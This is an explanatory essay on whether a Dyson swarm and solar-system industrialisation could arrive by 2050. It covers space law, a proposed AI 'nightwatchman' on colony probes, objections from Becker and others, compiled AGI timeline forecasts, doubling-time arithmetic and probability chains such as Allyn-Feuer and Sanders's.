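Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled a Dyson swarm could have far more energy than all other countries combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how this could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology gives one country 90% of world output. Its rivals would normally catch up once it reached the limits of technology, but they couldn't if it had already taken 90% of the solar system's resources. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything.

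Repeated doubling is one way that might happen. If two rival countries' machines in space double equally fast, a one-year head start makes the leader's twice as large if each doubling takes a year, 8 times as large if it takes four months, and 4,096 times as large if it takes one month. The later country could close the gap only by sending a seed larger by the same factor.

A country that sends self-replicating machinery to Mercury a year after its rival might well be able to keep up. Machinery that can multiply on Mercury could almost certainly multiply on Earth too, and the later country would hardly leave it idle for a year. If its machines doubled as fast on Earth as its rival's did in space, it could launch a correspondingly larger seed a year later without falling behind, provided it had enough rockets to lift it.

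This reply works only while industry on Earth can keep growing. Land and waste heat limit that growth to about six to nine doublings of today's energy use, while a full swarm would allow more than 40. Once growth on Earth stopped, every month's delay in space would matter. Until then, the country with the most industry on Earth would probably have a bigger advantage than the first country to land on Mercury. The leader would also need its rivals' tolerance, because anyone who could scatter debris among its collectors could start the kind of cascade Lacki describes.

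### Space law and police probes

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets every country explore and use space, but forbids countries to claim the Moon or a planet "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Governments and lawyers disagree about whether a company may own what it digs up there. Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, which argues that space should remain a commons, says that until recently the usual reading of the treaty ruled this out. US law has allowed it since 2015, and the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led agreements, also treat mining as compatible with the treaty.

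Under the American interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty, a company could mine all of Mercury without claiming the planet. The treaty makes governments responsible for their companies and requires them to consult others about harmful interference, but no court or agency enforces it. Tricco and Leaua see little political will to negotiate a new treaty.

Enforcement would be even harder across interstellar distances, because news of a violation ten light years away takes ten years to arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a government might first send "police probes" everywhere to stop anyone else from settling without permission. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops a related idea that *AI 2040*'s space supplement mentions in passing. Every probe would carry a superintelligent AI that stayed more powerful than anything else in the colony. Settlers could govern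 themselves, but the AI would stop them from seizing other people's resources, causing suffering on an astronomical scale, or doing anything that could destroy other star systems. It would inspect large factories and computers, and no probe could leave the colony without a copy of it.

Forethought admits that a bad set of rules could become permanent and that one bug could affect every colony at once. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow code. Nobody knows how to give such guarantees today.

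### Objections of physics, engineering and motive

The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker attacks this whole vision in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* sums up his verdict as "implausible and morally fraught". Part of his case, according to Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* (2025), is that the tech billionaires promoting the vision have little expertise in engineering or astrophysics and little besides money to support their arguments. That's a good reason to ignore a chief executive's dates for colonising the galaxy, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong and Sandberg, who published their assumptions and calculations for anyone to check.

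On the StarTalk podcast, Becker also raised physical problems with settling Mars, such as radiation and toxic salts in the soil. These are serious for people but much less so for machines. No known law of physics forbids a Dyson swarm, but heat and collisions limit how fast it could grow and how long it would last without maintenance.

The engineering objection is much stronger, at least for the 2040s. Armstrong and Sandberg expected self-copying machines and AI to be developed "over the next few millennia", and their 31-year timeline starts only once those machines are working on Mercury. Forecasters who expect a swarm before 2050 have to assume that AGI will cut that development time to a decade or two.

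Astronomers have also looked for other civilisations' swarms without success. *Dyson Spheres* describes a search of 384 nearby Sun-like stars that found no good candidates, and a wider search whose four best candidates were probably distant red giants. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes from as many as 388 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had left five billion years ago at 99% of light speed. Swarms may be harder to build than they seem. Intelligent life may also be very rare, in which case we can't infer anything about the engineering from the absence of visible swarms or probes.

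*The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of Becker's book, compares the believers to the alchemists who took Emperor Rudolf II's money. Physicists did turn another metal into gold in 1980, but the process cost far more than the gold was worth. A Dyson swarm could likewise be possible but not worth building. An advanced civilisation might be content with a tiny fraction of its star's light, especially if everyone already lived well.

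Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this would have to be true of everyone. If a single religious group, persecuted minority or club of space enthusiasts wanted to expand and had the means, expansion would begin, and others might join in to avoid being left behind. The reply is persuasive for a civilisation that lasts a million years and has energy to spare. It's weaker for the 2040s, when a small group would still need rockets, a launch licence and a million tonnes of machinery, and any large government could stop it.

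## From assumptions to dates and probabilities

Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years for taking Mercury apart have no starting date. To turn a plan like theirs into a calendar year, a forecaster has to add up three things:

date of milestone = date of AGI + years until industry is fully automated + number of doublings × doubling time

If AGI arrives at the start of 2030, industry takes five years to automate, and output then doubles every year, anything that needs ten doublings will happen in 2045. But forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive and by a factor of ten or more about the doubling time.

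### Dates for AGI

The earliest dates are mostly for the weakest systems. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people do. Full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Forecasts about automated science should start from full AGI, so Legg's view implies a starting date in the early 2030s.

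Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years. Company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic lately. Todd found that when they promised something in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion gives late 2028 to late 2035, though Todd's rule is based on only 18 months of progress.

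Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared forecasts with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance, and Erdil about a 20% chance, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. They disagree mainly over whether AI can keep improving itself quickly with a fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably take over AI research completely in 2027 and that progress will then accelerate. Erdil doesn't think the evidence for such a self-improvement loop is strong enough.

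Both have changed their forecasts before. Kokotajlo moved his date later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026). In 2023, Erdil said AI that could do any remote job was 40 years away, and on an Epoch AI podcast in 2025 he said about 30. His median for full automation is now 2040.

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which also uses a demanding definition. AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor. In the survey, conducted in April and May 2026, the median expert expected most of the panel to agree in 2050 that such AI exists, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2047.

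Both answers assume that it happens before 2100, which the median member of each group considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. The panels may also be too cautious. They expected AI to complete three-to-four-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR measured just over three hours in May, before the survey closed.

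Forecasters on Metaculus give dates much closer to those of the company leaders. In November 2026, their median forecast in *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2030, about three years earlier than it had been at the start of the year. Their median for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass an easier list of tests, was September 2027.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date or probability |
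|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that does what most people can do mentally | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with human-level cognition across a broad range | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Metaculus | AI that passes a fixed list of tests | Median April 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
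| Superforecasters | AI that beats top professionals at affordable cost | Median 2047, if this century |
| Experts | The same | Median 2050, if this century |

### Turning them into milestones

The table below uses 2030 and 2047 for AGI and allows five years to automate industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* shows where a figure like five years could come from. An automated sector reinvests everything it makes, while the old economy adds a fixed share of its own output every year. The automated sector becomes as large as today's whole economy after

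years = ln(1 + g × k / s) / g

Here g is the sector's growth rate, k is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, and s is the share of the old economy's output that goes into automation. Suppose the sector doubles every year (g = 0.69) and k is 1.4, roughly the US ratio. The time needed would be 3.4 years if the old economy invested 10% of its output, about five years at 3%, and about 6.6 years at 1%. The calculation assumes that suitable robots are already on sale on the first day.

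Covering all land with solar panels takes 8.4 doublings of today's energy use, and building a complete Dyson swarm takes about 48 doublings of a million-tonne seed. The table assumes that AGI arrives at the start of the year and that the seed is already working on Mercury five years later.

| Doubling time | Solar on all land, AGI in 2030 | Solar on all land, AGI in 2047 | Finished swarm, AGI in 2030 | Finished swarm, AGI in 2047 |
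|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2035 | 2052 | 2039 | 2056 |
| Four months | 2037 | 2054 | 2051 | 2068 |
| One year | 2043 | 2060 | 2083 | 2100 |
| Two years | 2051 | 2068 | 2131 | 2148 |

If AGI arrives in 2030, automation ends in 2035, which leaves 15 years before 2050. A swarm takes 48 doublings, so it is finished by then only if its machinery doubles about every 3.75 months or faster. If AGI arrives in 2047, automation lasts until 2052, so the swarm can't be finished by 2050 however fast the machinery doubles.

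Today's production methods fall far short of that, even with robots doing all the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates that an economy with its factories running at full capacity could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year, doubling in about seven months. If energy were free, the rate would rise to only about 1.5, doubling in five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder's redesigned economy doubles in four to eight months, so even its best case falls just short.

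A smaller swarm would relax the condition only a little. A swarm a thousandth of the full size would still need about 38 doublings, each taking less than five months.

Each extra month of doubling time delays the swarm by four years but land-covering solar by less than nine months. For solar, the date of AGI usually matters more. With yearly doubling, covering the land before 2050 requires AGI by the middle of 2036. The Metaculus forecast was roughly a 75% chance of AGI by October 2036, while forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply less than 20%. Two readers who agree on everything about factories and panels could therefore give this milestone probabilities that differ about fourfold, even before considering whether governments would allow it.

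Growth might also speed up. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all 48 take just under ten years, and the swarm is complete in late 2044. But the last doubling would then take less than three days, and cargo can't cross the inner solar system that fast. If each doubling takes at least three months, the swarm is complete in 2051 instead.

The formula doesn't account for inventing the machinery, a step that Epoch AI finds mostly unexamined. If AGI arrives in 2030, engineers would have about 11 years to spare before 2050 with monthly doubling, or three years if each doubling takes three months.

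### Five premises at 70%

A date from the table applies only if several premises are all true. Suppose AGI arrives on time and someone assigns a 70% chance to each of the five technical premises: faster research, self-expanding industry, planet-scale energy, cheap launch, and machinery that multiplies in space. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

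They probably aren't independent, because very capable AI would help with all of them. Imagine that AI turns out either brilliant at physical engineering or mediocre at it, with equal odds. If it is brilliant, each premise has a 95% chance. If it is mediocre, each has 45%. The average for each premise is still 70%, but the chance that all five hold is now

½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.45⁵ ≈ 40%

In this example, each premise that holds is evidence that AI is brilliant, which raises the probability of the next premise to 79% after one has held and 93% after four. A forecaster who simply multiplies five 70% probabilities together ignores this evidence. The joint probability still can't exceed 70%, however strongly the premises are linked.

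One premise can also make another less likely. Cheap solar power and data centers on the ground, for example, would leave fewer customers for orbital versions, and rapid automation might frighten voters into stopping it. Multiplying the 40% in the earlier example by a 40% chance of AGI by the necessary date and a 70% chance of permission gives about 11%.

Matthew Barnett, Erdil's colleague at the time, said on the Epoch AI podcast that he expected AI capable of producing 30% yearly growth within about 10 to 15 years. But he was only 70 to 80% sure that such AI would actually lead to that growth, and accounting for this extra step moved his median date for the growth itself to 20 years away or slightly more.

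### A chain of ten steps

The best-known long calculation of this kind is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), written for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a chance of roughly 10 to 45%. The paper defines "transformative" AGI as AI, including robots, that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. Its arrival corresponds more closely to the formula's date of full automation than to its date of AGI.

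"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates a probability for each of ten steps, assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. Events since its publication have tested some of these estimates, though none of the steps is due until 2043.

| Step | Estimate in 2023 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Nobody has them, but AI now proves famous theorems |
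| AGI learns faster than people | 40% | Current AI still needs far more data than people do |
| Human-level work costs under $25 an hour | 16% | AI is usually far cheaper on the tasks it can do |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Robots fold laundry, and makers built 16,000 humanoids in 2025 |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | Construction is growing fast, but nobody knows how much AGI needs |
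| No derailment by regulation | 70% | The US briefly restricted exports of one AI model |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Barely tested |
| No derailment by war | 70% | No war over Taiwan so far |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | None so far |

The product is 0.4%. The cost step lowers it most and has been tested most clearly, though only in part. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. Binder reports that AI is typically far cheaper than people at jobs such as transcription and routine translation, and that the cost of a given level of ability falls rapidly every year. The 16% estimate for this step now looks too low, although the hardest human work may need much more computing than translation does.

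The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence, since less than four of the 20 years have passed. In 2023, the combined chance of the last five steps was 38%. If the risk were spread evenly over the period, reaching the end of 2026 without a disaster would raise that chance to about 45%.

Even raising the algorithm, learning and cost steps to 90% each gives a final probability of only about 8%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated complaints about the method and wrote that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds." To reach 50%, the ten steps would need to average 93%, and people rarely feel that sure about anything 20 years away. Splitting each step in two would lower the result further, because few people would then raise every estimate to the 97% needed to reach 50%.

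The bias runs the other way if a forecaster lists routes instead of steps. Ten independent routes to AGI with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. A long list can therefore make the same event look nearly impossible or quite likely. (The conjunction fallacy is a good reason to multiply at all, but it doesn't tell a forecaster where to stop dividing.)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their method could go wrong by missing alternative routes or by failing to adjust each probability for the success of earlier steps. They believe they avoided both errors. They did adjust several probabilities, for instance by assuming that the approach of AGI would make war and regulation more likely. But their adjustment for timing looks too small. If the software steps succeed, they may well succeed early, and a war in 2038 can't derail something that companies finished deploying in 2035.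 Halving the period at risk would raise the odds of avoiding all five derailments from 38% to about 61%.

### Forecasts for five years after AGI

Some forecasters have skipped the chain of assumptions and estimated the outcome directly. will_aldred (2024) asked Metaculus forecasters, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* Their forecast was 1% around the end of 2024, from 37 forecasters, and 0.3% in early November 2025, from 46. The question belongs to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) series, which assumes AGI has not caused human extinction, so the low probability doesn't reflect expectations that AGI will kill everyone first.

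On a related question, forecasters gave a 0.8% chance that another spacecraft will have overtaken Voyager 1 as the farthest from Earth by then. Voyager 1 is about one light-day away, so a probe flying at 1% of the speed of light would pass it in a little over three months. These forecasters don't share Cotra's expectation of near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two.

Forecasters still expect rapid change by ordinary standards. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024), the median of 28 forecasters is 422,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 48 terawatts, or 2.7 times today's use. Five yearly doublings would give 576 terawatts, but Binder's model starts more slowly, with electricity doubling in about four years and again in another two. The forecast and the model therefore nearly agree for the first five years. Metaculus' median forecast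 for world economic growth at that point is 7.4% a year, well above any rate the world has sustained but far below a yearly doubling.

We can infer little about 2050 from the 0.3%. Under the assumptions in the milestone table, five years after AGI industry has only just finished automating, and the 48 doublings are still to come. Someone could therefore agree with the 0.3% and still expect a swarm in the 2040s. The group is also small, and few people can reliably distinguish a 0.3% chance from a 1% or 2% chance.

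### Why people with the same facts disagree

Different definitions explain part of the spread in AGI dates, but Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about the same event. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that such disputes depend largely on beliefs about history and technological change. They divide people into "transformationalists", who think AI will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists treat the change as inevitable, which leaves no use for calculating probabilities, while weak ones call it likely.

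Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three non-technical questions: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology takes over the long run. The third affects the number of doublings. Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off but argues that a new one then takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. A skeptic looking at the same curves sees that each one flattened. The accelerating view is older than computers. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal mining and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

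Fisher and Severini are persuasive about why the arguments rarely end, but not every disagreement is philosophical. Engineers can test whether solar film can generate as much energy in ten days as it took to make, or whether a lunar factory can make 95% of its own parts. People's general views of history matter most where no such test exists yet, as with the doubling time of machinery on Mercury.

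Erdil and Barnett's forecasts show how much the starting point matters. They worked at the same organisation with the same data, yet in 2025 their estimates of the time until very fast growth differed by a factor of two or three. Before studying AI, Erdil would have guessed that growth of 30% a year was 200 years away, while Barnett would have guessed the late 21st century. When they discussed which evidence should count on the Epoch AI podcast, Erdil gave little weight to AI's success in mathematics, because the economy pays very few people to do it. He cared more about ordinary competence, where progress looked slow. Anthropic's Claude, for example, had needed about 72 hours to get out of an early cave in a Pokémon game.

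Erdil has since changed his view of that evidence. According to Patel, he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games store, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. He still expects full automation in 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.
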